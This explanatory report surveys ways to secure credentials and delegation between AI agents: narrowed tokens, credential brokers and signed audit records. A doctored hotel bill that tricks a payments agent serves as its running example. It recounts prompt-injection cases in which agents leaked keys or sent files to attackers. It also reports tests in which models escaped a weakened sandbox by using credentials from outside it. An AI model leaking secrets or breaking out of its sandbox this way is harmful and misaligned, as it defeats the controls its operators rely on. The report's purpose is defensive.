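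Macaroons are fairly easy to revoke. The payment service needs the root key for every check, and it can keep a different key for each macaroon in a database. Birgisson and colleagues point out that deleting the key then revokes the macaroon and every narrower copy made from it. However, every instance of the service must be able to reach that database.

Some supporters of narrowing want to revoke authority faster than offline checks allow. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the system immediately invalidate active tokens across the whole chain if an agent starts to behave suspiciously. To reject those tokens, a service needs up-to-date revocation information. AgentCap checks for revocation at every step of a chain, and Mandato's proxy refuses all calls when its revocation information is too old. Both designs therefore reintroduce a central component whose failure can stop the work.

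The hardest problem may be deciding how narrow a token should be. Alice's ten-minute token works well if the payments agent only has to make a payment. But suppose the hotel charged in euros, and the agent needs to look up an exchange rate. Its token doesn't cover that, and it can't widen the token itself, so it has to go back to the orchestrator, which may have finished and shut down. Developers who run into this a few times will be tempted to hand out broad tokens just in case, which loses most of the benefit of narrowing them.

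Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INTERSAGE*, propose narrowing authority along a four-stage chain that begins with the agent's developer. But they also write that the permissions a group of agents will need "cannot be statically pre-computed". Tomašev and colleagues see a related difficulty, which is that an agent may be able to do a task but unable to judge which other agents should be given authority for it. They suggest that the agent consult an outside verifier, which would add another server call at the handoff.

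Suresh and Gao compared their system, AgentCap, with Progent, in which the model writes restrictions for each task as it goes. Progent often limited a tool to the values the model predicted, then blocked legitimate calls that used others. AgentCap checks where a sensitive value came from instead of predicting it. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentCap completed 78.35% of ordinary tasks and Progent completed 68.04%. The comparison was run by AgentCap's own developers and tested restrictions on tool calls, not on handoffs between agents. It still suggests that a sender who fixes exact values too early will block some legitimate work.

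Token exchange handles this somewhat better, because the payments agent can ask the token service for another permission when it needs one, and a policy can determine whether it gets one. But an attacker could exploit this by misleading the agent into asking. A reasonable compromise is to fix the values that a trusted system already knows, such as Alice's account number, and set only an upper limit on the others.

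Adoption is the most immediate obstacle. In slides from a talk on macaroons, Madden (2024) lists reasons not to use them: they have no standard, and the library most people treat as one is quirky and not widely liked. Biscuit has a specification and had a major release in June 2025, but Eclipse Biscuit still lists support for version 3.2 in Java and Go as work to do. A company with services in several languages would have to check that they all enforce the same restrictions.

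Madden also describes a way to use macaroons inside OAuth. An agent adds restrictions as ordinary OAuth fields, such as scope and expiry. The receiving service sends the token to the token service, which returns what the token permits under those restrictions. The receiving service doesn't need to know that the token is a macaroon. Handoffs work offline, but each use of the token may now require a call to the token service.

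Even this doesn't help with an outside payment provider that accepts only its own API key. Alice's company could put a gateway in front of the provider to check her ten-minute token and then make the call with the key. The restrictions would hold only if the agents could reach the provider only through the gateway and never got the key.

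## The broker view: agents never hold the credentials

A broker is a component outside the model that holds credentials and controls which calls use them. One example is a gateway that holds the provider's API key without exposing it to the agent. Supporters of brokers assume that someone will eventually mislead the model. A misled agent can reveal any secret it can read, as METR's agent did when an intruder asked for its key, so the agent shouldn't be able to read any.

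Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design for its hosted agents in which code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose the tokens, which an attacker could then use to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic fixed this by moving the tokens out of reach of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. Narrower tokens were the obvious alternative, but they depend on a guess about what the model can't do with limited access, and that guess could become wrong as models improve.

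A model may also search for secrets when no attacker is involved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could only be solved by escaping. In those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

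Brokers come in three main designs: a vault that issues temporary credentials, a proxy that adds a key to outgoing requests, and a gateway that checks each call and makes it for the agent.

### A vault that issues temporary credentials

Suppose the expense assistant needs to check a company database to confirm that Alice took the trip. Lynch and Panchal, in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, describe how Vault, a widely used store for secrets, would handle the query:

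1. Alice signs in, and the agent exchanges her token for one that identifies both of them.
2. The agent sends this token to an MCP server and asks for her travel records.
3. The MCP server uses the token to log in to Vault.
4. Vault reads Alice's groups from the token and looks up what those groups may do.
5. Vault creates a temporary database username and password with those permissions and gives them to the MCP server.
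6. The MCP server runs the query and returns the records.

The model never sees the password because the MCP server collects it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a more direct arrangement, available since Vault 1.21, in which the agent logs in with its SPIFFE identity and retrieves the secret itself. The agent needs no stored password to reach the vault, but it then holds a secret that a doctored hotel bill could lead it to reveal.

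The database's log shows only the temporary username. Vault's audit log stores a hash of that name, so an investigator can have Vault hash the username and then search for the matching entry. Every component logs the same ID, which connects the entry to Alice's request. The trail is weaker if the company uses permanent database accounts and only rotates their passwords, because several sessions may then share one account.

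This design requires a service where the vault can create accounts. The company's own database allows this, but an outside payment provider may offer only a permanent API key.

### A proxy that adds the key on the way out

A proxy can work with a permanent key. In Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), the payments agent would run in a sandbox that contains no key, and a payment would go like this:

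1. The agent sends an ordinary encrypted request to the payment provider.
2. The sandbox's network diverts the request to a proxy on the same machine.
3. The proxy decrypts it. It can do this because the sandbox trusts a temporary certificate authority that Cloudflare created for that sandbox alone.
4. The proxy identifies the sandbox, looks up the key for it and adds the key to the request.
5. The proxy sends the request to the provider and returns the answer.

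Docker uses a similar method and gives the agent a placeholder such as `proxy-managed` instead of a key. If the hotel bill misled the payments agent, the request would look like this before and after the proxy:

```
from the agent    key=proxy-managed    pay 412.00 to acct-2291
from the proxy    key=(the real key)   pay 412.00 to acct-2291
```

The key is safe, but the money still goes to the wrong account.

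*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment with a proxy beside each agent, and notes that an attacker who takes over an agent gets access to the proxy but not to the keys. This is an improvement, because the attacker can't copy a key and keep using it from somewhere else. But the attacker can still send requests through the proxy while controlling the agent. The proxy limits how often the agent calls, which services it reaches and how much data it sends, and none of those limits would catch a request with the wrong account number.

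Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) argue in *CapSeal* that a general-purpose proxy leaves the agent with too much power. Their broker fixes the method, address and format of the request in advance and rejects any other request. For remote logins, it runs one of a few approved commands itself, so the agent never gets an open connection.

The CapSeal paper tested whether prompts could extract an API key. Two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it every time, while CapSeal never did. The paper also tested whether an agent could use a credential outside its permitted scope, but no agent did so in any of the three systems, including the two without CapSeal's restrictions. The experiment therefore supports hiding the key but doesn't show whether the restrictions help. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request.

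### A gateway that checks the call and makes it

A gateway offers the agent a list of tools and calls them on its behalf. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes one that treats the model as untrusted and blocks every call that no policy permits. Cedar is the language for writing those policies. A rule for Alice's company might be:

```
permit (
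  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments__repay",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("account") &&
  context.input.payee == principal.getTag("account") &&
  context.input.amount <= 1000
};
```

The payments agent asks the gateway to make a repayment and presents Alice's signed token. The gateway verifies the token and reads her account number from it. It compares that number with the payee in the agent's request and checks the amount. If both checks pass, it calls the payment tool and returns the result.

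The payee and the amount come from the model, but the account number comes from the token, which the hotel bill can't change. The gateway would therefore block the payment to account 2291. It also hides any tool that the policies would always block, so a payment tool might never appear in the receipts agent's list.

Cedar has no loops, which lets other software analyse the rules before they take effect. That analysis can find rules that permit nothing, permit everything, or conflict with each other. It can't show whether a consistent rule is the one the company meant to write. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the text sets a refund limit of "$500 or less", but the sample code permits only amounts below 500. The slip is harmless there, but a similar one could just as easily permit too much.

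A gateway can also wait until the agent has finished before it acts. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes coding agents that can read a repository but only propose changes to it. Once the agent has finished, ordinary software checks the number and kinds of changes it proposed, and removes any secrets or unwanted links before anything reaches the repository. An expense system could do the same, since Alice can wait a few minutes for her money. Waiting would be harder for an agent that needs the result of one change before it can plan the next.

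### The case made in *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi make the fullest argument for a broker. They assume an attacker controls everything the model writes and ask whether the agent could still exceed the authority it was given. They consider four threats: the confused deputy, theft of a token, injected text that gets an agent to acquire or use permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority.

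From these they derive eight requirements, and compare them with what four popular frameworks provide by default. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are toolkits for building agents, and they met none of the eight. MCP did better:

| Requirement | Threats it addresses | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each handoff to a human's grant | confused deputy, compromised sub-agent | partly |
| Narrow authority at each handoff | all except theft | no |
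| Bind each token to one workload | theft | partly |
| Keep credentials short-lived | theft, excess permissions | yes |
| Rotate keys automatically | theft | partly |
| Make revocation take effect promptly | confused deputy, compromised sub-agent | partly |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | helps investigate all four | no |
| Decide access outside the model | all four | partly |

They consider the last requirement essential, because if the model decides who gets access, an attacker who controls the model decides too.

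For their comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, read the relevant code in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. Their finding about the three toolkits is credible, and Mellafe Zuvic independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. But the finding covers only the defaults. None of the toolkits is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks. The MCP ratings are less certain. In another table in the same paper, MCP gets no credit for rotation or revocation and partial credit for its log.

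Their own broker is about 160 lines of Python. Each agent proves its workload identity and receives a non-bearer token that lists what the agent may do. At a handoff, the broker issues the next agent a new token that is narrower, short-lived and bound to that agent's identity. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token, applies its limits and records the chain of delegation. Revoking a token also revokes every token derived from it.

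The broker blocked all four threats and 11 direct attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction or using a token whose parent had been revoked. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average with the broker and all 8,100 without it. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

The comparison with 8,100 is less impressive than it sounds, because Dantuluri and Sundi wrote the undefended system themselves, gave every agent the same all-powerful token and let the model decide what was allowed. An attacker who controlled the model was bound to reach everything. The figure of 1.5 is just the average size of the tasks they chose to delegate. They acknowledge that the ratio depends on the size of the simulated environment, and put more weight on the defended figure not growing with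 it. That is fair, but any correct access check would have the same property.

The 11 attacks are better evidence than the 200,000 forgeries because they target different parts of the design, whereas a random guess at a signature almost never succeeds. However, the authors tested a broker they built themselves and haven't released its code, so outsiders can't try their own attacks. One further attack succeeded, in which an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity used the victim's stolen token. The authors state their assumption that attackers can't present that identity, so the broker's security depends on the attestation that verifies it.

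Whether the broker stops confused deputies also depends on how specifically the resource is defined, because the broker checks pairs of a tool and a resource. If the permitted pair were "pay" and "account 7730", it would refuse to pay account 2291. If the pair were "pay" and "payment service", it would allow the theft, because the payment would be within the authority it had granted.

The tests included no live model, and the timing was measured on a laptop, so it leaves out the network trip to a separate broker. The measurements come from the small demonstration, not from LLM Shield, a product built on the same principles and sold by the authors' employer, VotalAI. The paper shows that a short program can enforce these rules quickly, but not how well a company's broker would resist real attackers.

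### A rich target and a single point of failure

A broker stores in one place the secrets an attacker would otherwise have to find one by one. Jin and colleagues concede that their broker "remains a high-value target" and suggest running it in protected hardware.

Recent thefts show how valuable a central credential store is to attackers. In October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, and reached a machine with a credential that could decrypt customers' stored settings. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that the intruder decrypted the settings of up to about 100,000 workspaces and searched them for AI keys. By November, 15 AI developer platforms had disclosed security incidents from October. OpenCode Console, which manages its users' keys for several AI providers, was among that month's victims. According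 to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), some users reported fraudulent charges of more than $1,000.

Both companies had concentrated other people's keys as a broker does, though neither ran a broker of the kind described here. A company that runs its own broker at least avoids storing its keys with those of thousands of strangers.

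Attackers can also target the broker's software. In March 2026 criminals published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that routes requests to AI models. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that researchers linked the stolen files to 2,488 company domains. The secrets came from machines that build software, not from the gateways' own stores, so the case is stronger evidence of the risk in trusting a gateway's code than of the risk in trusting its vault.

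Working without a broker isn't very safe either. Before the healthcare deployment added its proxies, an audit found keys scattered across startup scripts and configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read. A broker gives the security team one place to defend and to replace keys. It is also ordinary software, not a language model, so nobody can persuade it to reveal a secret.

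If all agents share a single gateway, an outage there would stop every agent, as would an outage of the token service. Lynch and Panchal list dependence on Vault as a limitation of their own design. Running a proxy on the same machine as the sandbox, as Cloudflare does, limits the effect of a proxy failure to the agents on that machine. But each proxy is another trusted component to maintain. GitHub relies on three such components for its coding agents: a firewall, a proxy for model traffic and an MCP gateway.

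### The broker as a confused deputy

A proxy that adds the payment key to every request from the sandbox has the same flaw as Hardy's compiler, because it uses its own authority on whatever target the caller names.

*How we contain Claude across products* describes a related failure in a proxy that Anthropic built to control where an agent could send data. The proxy checked only the destination, so a misled agent could send files to an attacker's account at an approved address. Anthropic now requires such requests to carry the session's own token. The standard isolation software around the proxy held up, and Anthropic advises others to be wary of custom components, which would include a custom-built broker.

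The fix is to tell the broker whose authority applies, using evidence the model can't write. AWS's gateway does this with the signed token. But a payments agent that handles many claims at once might still attach Bob's token to Alice's request, unless the system gives each claim its own session.

### When the broker's key hides the user

If the gateway pays every claim with the company's single API key, the provider's log shows the gateway as the caller each time. The investigator still can't tell from the log who was behind a request, just as with the first log line, which showed the expense system as the caller.

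Leaving the user's identity out of a request also affects access control. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that when an agent uses a service account with broad access, the agent has to filter out what the user shouldn't see. An injected instruction could then expose everything the account can access. The article recommends token exchange instead, which AWS added to its broker in April 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026).

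The settings still affect whether the new token identifies the agent. AWS's worked example, which connects an agent to Salesforce, sends no actor token, so the new token would presumably name the employee but not the agent. Salesforce's records may still show which application made the request.

A provider that accepts only an API key can't identify Alice. The broker's log is then the main evidence that connects the payment to her. Jin and colleagues chain their log entries cryptographically, so that later changes can be detected. But the same component grants access, makes the call and writes the entry, so an attacker who took it over before the payment could record a false history from the start.

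## The evidence view: sign every handoff and output

If a broker writes the only record of its own calls, an investigator has to trust the broker. Supporters of signed evidence want each party to a handoff to produce a record that the others can't alter or forge. They also think a credential is the wrong kind of proof. Alice's token shows that the payments agent was allowed to make a payment for her, but not what the orchestrator asked for or what the agent then sent to the payment service.

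Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reduce such an investigation to asking which company's system released these exact bytes and whether the company before it in the chain authorised that particular handoff. A permission issued beforehand can't answer either question.

### Logs and trace identifiers

Many companies already link the steps of a request with trace identifiers. W3C's *Trace Context* standardises the web headers that carry them, and OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit for collecting logs and timings, supports those headers.

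When Alice submits her claim, the expense system generates a trace ID of 32 hexadecimal digits. Each component passes this ID on and adds a 16-digit ID for its own step, which the next component records as the parent of whatever it does. The headers on the last two calls might be:

```
orchestrator to payments agent
   00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
payments agent to payment service
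   00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

If every component logs its header, an investigator can search for the trace ID and rebuild the whole claim. The results would include the receipts agent, which none of the tokens named.

The headers are unsigned plain text, so any component that handles a request can change them. A compromised payments agent could copy the trace ID from one of Bob's payroll requests, and the monitoring system would file the £412 payment under payroll. Anyone with write access to the stored logs could also change the trace ID afterwards.

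Trace IDs also carry no information about authority. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request to start a new IETF working group, Kühlewind (2026) argued that logs, traces and authorization systems each capture part of what happened. No common standard connects them when a request crosses from one organisation to another.

### Hash chains and signatures

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system that runs outside the agent's machine, each row of the log has a sequence number $n$, a decision $d_n$ and a hash that also covers the previous row's hash:

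$$h_n = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{n-1},\ n,\ d_n).$$

If someone changes the account number in row 40, the row's hash no longer matches its content, and correcting that hash breaks the link to row 41. A program that recomputes the chain from the beginning will find the first break.

But an administrator who can rewrite the whole table can also recompute every later hash. The company can detect this only if it keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't reach. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain for this purpose, because outsiders would still have to trust a company that runs its own append-only log.

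A signature adds evidence of who wrote the row. If the machine running the payments agent signs each row, an outsider can't insert one without the machine's private key. But neither signatures nor hashes show that the log is complete. If the agent never logs the payment to account 2291, every hash and signature in its log is still correct.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) wants auditors to compare the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write. In a worked example with invented records, a firm says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway all show the same recipient and attachment.

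For a second email, the agent logged that a user had confirmed it in the chat window, and the gateway logged the delivery. The authorization server has no matching approval, so if its log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's statement. A third email can't be judged because the firm lost an hour of that log in a storage migration.

The same comparison would work at Alice's company. Every payment must go through the payment service, so a payment missing from the agent's log would still appear in the service's log. An action that doesn't go through an independent service is much harder to check.

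### Human Delegation Provenance

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposed putting the record in a token that travels with the task. HDP stands for Human Delegation Provenance. For Alice's claim, a simplified token might contain:

```
principal   alice
intent      "Repay my hotel bill and two train tickets"
hop 1       expense-orchestrator   "Get the total, then repay Alice"
hop 2       receipts-agent         "Read the receipts and summarise them"
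hop 3       payments-agent         "Pay £412 to account 2291"
```

The protocol builds and checks it in four steps:

1. An issuer, probably the expense system, records Alice's request and the limits she set. It signs them to produce the root signature, $\sigma_0$.
2. Each agent that handles the task submits a hop with its name, the time and a description of how it understood the task.
3. The issuer signs the new hop together with the root signature and all the earlier hops, including their signatures:

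$$\sigma_n = \mathrm{Sign}(\sigma_0,\ hop_1,\ \dots,\ hop_{n-1},\ hop_n).$$

4. An auditor checks every signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting a server.

Changing hop 2 would invalidate its signature and the one on hop 3. The descriptions are the most useful addition, because an investigator can see where the task drifted from Alice's request. In this token, the account number first appears in hop 3, which suggests it didn't come from Alice.

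But the agents write those descriptions themselves, and the issuer signs whatever it receives. Dalugoda's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026), an October revision of the design, therefore recommends that a gateway or other component outside the agent record the hop if it can observe what the agent did.

In the current version, the agents sign nothing. The signature on hop 3 proves that the issuer recorded a handoff to the payments agent, but not that the payments agent accepted it or knew about it. Alice may not have signed anything either, since an issuer can sign on her behalf. The whole record depends on the issuer, just as the earlier log depended on the broker.

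Using one key for everything also weakens the argument for working offline. In March, Dalugoda contrasted HDP with token exchange, which needs a reachable server. The October draft concedes that only checking is offline, because an agent must contact the issuer to add a hop. If the issuer failed during Alice's claim, the agents could carry on working but would leave no record of it. (Dalugoda plans an optional version in which each agent signs with a temporary key that the previous agent has vouched for.)

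An attacker can also remove the end of the chain without making verification fail, because each signature covers earlier hops but not later ones. For example, an attacker could delete hop 3 and leave a valid record that ends with the receipts agent. The March paper's claim that removing a hop makes verification fail is true only if another hop comes after it. The October draft correctly treats completeness as a separate question from tampering.

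The purpose of the token also changed. In March, Dalugoda wanted the last agent in the chain to verify the record before acting. The October draft forbids services from using an HDP token in any access decision, because a second permission system gives attackers another target and can refuse requests in ways the first system wasn't built to handle. An auditor can still note a missing token, but a service can't block a payment because of it. When Dalugoda published the revision, the reference software still made the old checks.

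The *2025 AI Agent Index*, cited in the March paper, found cryptographic request signing in only one of 30 deployed agent systems.

### Why both companies should sign a handoff

Liu and Yu consider agents that belong to different companies and have no common issuer. For example, an outside firm might run the payments agent for Alice's company.

The first part of their design covers outputs. The software that hosts an agent hashes each output before releasing it and signs a record that includes the hash. The language model never holds the key and can't fill in the signed fields. (AIP's optional completion blocks, by contrast, rely on the agent to sign its own result.)

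If the receipts agent's host had signed the summary, and somebody had kept a copy of the text, the investigator could prove that the summary already contained account 2291 when it left that agent. But the host would sign the summary whether the account number was correct or a stranger's, so the signature would only be an accurate record of the step that led to the theft.

The second part covers handoffs, and Liu and Yu compare three ways to record them:

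- **Signed list:** each record contains a hash of the record before it, called its parent. The company running the new agent signs the result.
- **Merkle chain:** each record contains one combined hash of all the earlier records. This can allow a short proof about a single earlier step, but still only one company signs.
- **Co-signed graph:** when a handoff crosses between companies, both sign the same statement. It contains the parent record's hash and the full contents of the new record.

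While all the keys are safe, any of these designs will expose a record that someone has edited, moved or removed from the middle. Now suppose a thief steals the payments firm's signing key and wants a payment of £9,000 to look like part of Alice's claim. The thief writes this record:

```
parent      hash of the orchestrator's record for Alice's claim
agent       payments-agent
output      hash of "pay 9000.00 to acct-2291"
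signature   payments firm      valid, made with the stolen key
signature   Alice's company    missing
```

The orchestrator's record isn't secret, so the thief can compute its hash. A verifier using the signed list finds the right hash and a valid signature, so it accepts the false parent. The Merkle chain fails the same way, because the thief can compute the combined hash from the same records. Under the co-signed graph, the verifier rejects the record because Alice's company never signed this handoff. Liu and Yu prove that a thief with only the firm's key would have to forge a signature or break the hash function to pass this check.

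The protection covers only handoffs between companies. In every design, the thief can still rewrite a sequence of records among the firm's own agents, and someone with both companies' keys can forge the handoff. If Alice's company ran all the agents, its signature alone would be enough for every step. The co-signed graph would then protect against a stolen key no better than the list does, and it wouldn't settle the kind of dispute that chain splicing causes inside one company.

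To measure the cost, Liu and Yu ran a live workflow on one computer. A parent process found a child agent through A2A (the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other). The child called an MCP tool, and a local Llama 3.1 model wrote the output. They ran 30 tasks with each kind of evidence, and separately tried a false claim made with only the child's key:

| | No evidence | Signed list | Co-signed graph |
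|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 770.8 ms | 826.2 ms | 813.1 ms |
| Size of the evidence | none | 1,868 bytes | 2,096 bytes |
| False parent, child's key only | nothing to check | accepted | rejected |

All the genuine tasks with evidence passed verification. Tasks with the co-signed graph took 42.3 ms (5.5%) longer than tasks without evidence. Tasks with the list took even longer, although the list involves less work, so part of the difference is probably noise. The direct timings are more reliable. With the co-signed graph, the child took 11.6 ms to issue its record and the verifier took 16.7 ms to check everything.

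In a second test on AWS, the two signers and a coordinator ran on small machines in three separate zones. All 1,000 valid paths passed. Issuing the evidence took 3.651 ms on average, and verifying it took 5.015 ms. The system also rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key. These times exclude encrypted connections, a key-management service and the model, all of which a real deployment would probably have.

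The prototype also rejected all 27,000 altered records in a fixed set of attacks. Liu and Yu sensibly present this as a check that the code enforces its own rules, not as a measure of how secure the design is.

Two practical limits matter more than the milliseconds. The parent company has to be online to sign, and the handoff fails if it refuses or doesn't reply in time. This is like depending on a token service, except that each company depends on its partner. The signature can also come too late. In the live workflow, the child called its tool before the parent co-signed. If that tool had made a payment, the money would have been sent before Alice's company could refuse.

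### Keeping two copies of each handoff

In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) use signatures from both sides to check bills for language models. The tokens in the title are the pieces of text that providers charge for, not credentials. In their setting, the agent's harness sends its model calls to a broker, which chooses a provider for each one and bills the user.

A dishonest broker could list one genuine receipt twice and leave another out. Each receipt would have a valid signature, and the total would add up. Their system, TokenProv, prevents this as follows:

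1. The sender signs a statement that identifies the call and commits to its contents.
2. The receiver checks the statement, then signs both the statement and the sender's signature.
3. Both keep a copy, and either can give it directly to an auditor.
4. The auditor counts the receipts on the bill. For each call $c$, the count must satisfy

$$N(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the evidence shows that a provider accepted } c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

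The broker can no longer hide a call just by leaving out its receipt, because the provider has the other half of the evidence. The handoff itself produces the independent record that Zhao asks for.

Du and colleagues tested TokenProv against attackers who could put valid signatures on false records. A system that only checked each record's signature accepted the first dishonest bill in all 100 runs. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempts, and so did an intermediate version that compared the handoffs and matched them to the bill. The protection in this test therefore came from comparing records.

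While a request ran, TokenProv added 54 to 66 ms of processing outside the model. That is small compared with the roughly 19 seconds that a request with eight model calls took on the smallest model. Storage is a bigger burden. The evidence for one request took up about 140 KiB, so a company handling a million such requests a day would add more than 140 GB each day.

Two copies of a signed handoff help only if an honest party holds one. When the broker and provider lied together, a handoff signed by both the harness and the broker exposed them in all 500 trials. But the audit passed in all 500 trials when the harness and broker hid an execution together, and again in all 500 when all three agreed on a false history. At Alice's company, an attacker who controlled the machine running both the orchestrator and the payments agent could presumably supply both signatures.

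### A common format for audit records

An investigator with records from three companies still has to fit them together. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

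Their draft, first published in May 2026 and revised in September, proposes four types of record:

- An interaction record contains what the user asked for or approved.
- A delegation record identifies who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- An action record describes a call at the point where it took effect.
- An authorization transition record shows a change in permissions, such as a new approval or an expiry. Reading these in order shows what an agent was allowed to do at any given moment.

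All four share a trace ID, and each record can point to an earlier event. For Alice's claim, the main records might be:

```
int-1   trace=T                 alice asks for a repayment
del-1   trace=T  parent=int-1   orchestrator to payments-agent, payments:create
act-1   trace=T  parent=del-1   payments-agent calls payment-service, create_payment
```

The user's software, the agents and the outside services each produce their own records. The payment service records the request it received, which may differ from the one the agent reports sending. An auditing service separate from the agent signs and stores the records. It can also register them in a transparency log, an append-only log that issues a receipt for each entry, so nobody can later deny that a record existed. Attestation can add evidence about the software that produced the record.

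The draft's sample action record includes the service and the operation but none of the values, so Alice's version would show a payment but not the account number, 2291. Zhao finds the same gap in the AIMS draft, whose minimum log fields leave out details such as an email's recipient. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders, so a later specification could add the missing values. They suggest replacing some content with a hash for privacy, but a hash can only confirm a copy that somebody has kept.

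In a mailing list reply to the proposal, Sweeney (2026) asked how the chain would work when one step uses a cookie, an API key or a custom session token. This is a fair question, since the payment provider may accept only an API key.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of every component collude. The architecture is also far from being a standard. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a meeting to form a working group in July 2026, and the September revision is still an individual proposal.

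### Tracing the account number

Delegation records would show how the payments agent got its authority, but not how account 2291 got from the hotel's file into the payment. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) records this second kind of history by extending W3C PROV, a standard for describing where data came from. W3C PROV links data to the activities that used or produced it and to the people or software responsible.

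PROV-AGENT adds prompts, model calls, responses and tool calls to these links. An investigator could start at the payment and work back through the payments agent's response and prompt to the summary, then through the receipts agent's response and prompt to the hotel bill. The investigator could also follow the links forwards to look for other payments that relied on the same file.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow that imitates one under development for metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics model tests possible settings and an agent asks GPT-4o to choose among them. Each choice influences the next, so one bad decision can affect the rest of the print. The system lets researchers retrieve the exact prompt and response behind a surprising choice and list the later decisions that depended on it.

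To use PROV-AGENT, developers have to add a marker to each tool and send model calls through a wrapper. A tool without the marker would leave a gap in the history. The paper shows what its queries can retrieve but doesn't measure how much they speed up an investigation. It also describes no signatures, so an investigator would have to trust whoever controls the database. PROV-AGENT records a fuller history than the signed handoffs do but protects it much less against falsification. A company could combine the two by signing each output and storing its hash in the PROV-AGENT graph.

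### Deciding whose keys count

A valid signature proves only that someone used a particular key. Liu and Yu's verifier keeps a list of approved companies and their public keys, and somebody has to decide who goes on it. If anyone could register, an attacker could create a company whose records looked as legitimate as those of Alice's employer.

HDP deliberately lets any organisation issue records without asking a central authority. This makes adoption easier but leaves the auditor to decide which issuers to trust. A stranger could set up an issuer and sign a token stating that Alice had approved a £9,000 payment. The signatures would all verify, so the auditor would have to know that this issuer had no right to speak for her.

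A stolen key also casts doubt on records signed before the theft. Suppose the payments firm discovers in June that a thief has had its key since May. The thief could have signed a record in June and dated it April, so the date inside a record doesn't prove when it was signed. Dalugoda requires auditors to take a known theft into account even when the signatures are mathematically valid. If a transparency log issued receipts for the earlier records in April, the investigator could still rely on them. Without those receipts, the investigator may be unable to distinguish the firm's genuine records from the thief's.

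## Do shorter lifetimes limit the damage?

A thief can use a stolen credential only while services accept it, and the simplest way to shorten that period is to make credentials expire sooner. According to Biometric Update, NIST advises that an agent's credential should last only as long as the agent needs it. GitGuardian argues that expiry often limits the damage from a theft even where revocation is slow or doesn't work everywhere.

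Others think even a few minutes is far too long. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that an agent making 100 calls a second could make 6,000 unauthorised ones in the minute before its token expires, compared with 60 for a person making one request a second. If attackers work at that speed, limiting what each credential can do and withdrawing it quickly may matter more than shortening its lifetime.

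### How long a stolen credential works

A stolen credential works until it expires or until the company detects the theft and withdraws it, whichever comes first. If the credential has time $L$ left, detection takes $D$, and withdrawal takes a further $R$ to reach every service, the thief has

$$W = \min(L,\ D + R).$$

Suppose a thief copies a brand-new credential from the payments agent, and the credential can be withdrawn instantly once someone notices. Suppose also that detection takes six hours, which is optimistic. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, puts the median time that intruders go undetected at 14 days, up from 11.

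| Credential | Theft detected after 6 hours | Theft detected after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day key | 6 hours | 14 days |
| 24-hour token | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

With six-hour detection, replacing the 90-day key with a 24-hour token gains almost nothing, because the company withdraws either one before it expires. If the thief takes the 24-hour token at a random moment in its life, the thief's average access time falls only from 6 hours to 5.25. Shortening the lifetime helps once it is below the company's response time. Companies with poor detection therefore gain the most from expiry, and METR, whose stolen key worked for three weeks, would have gained a lot.

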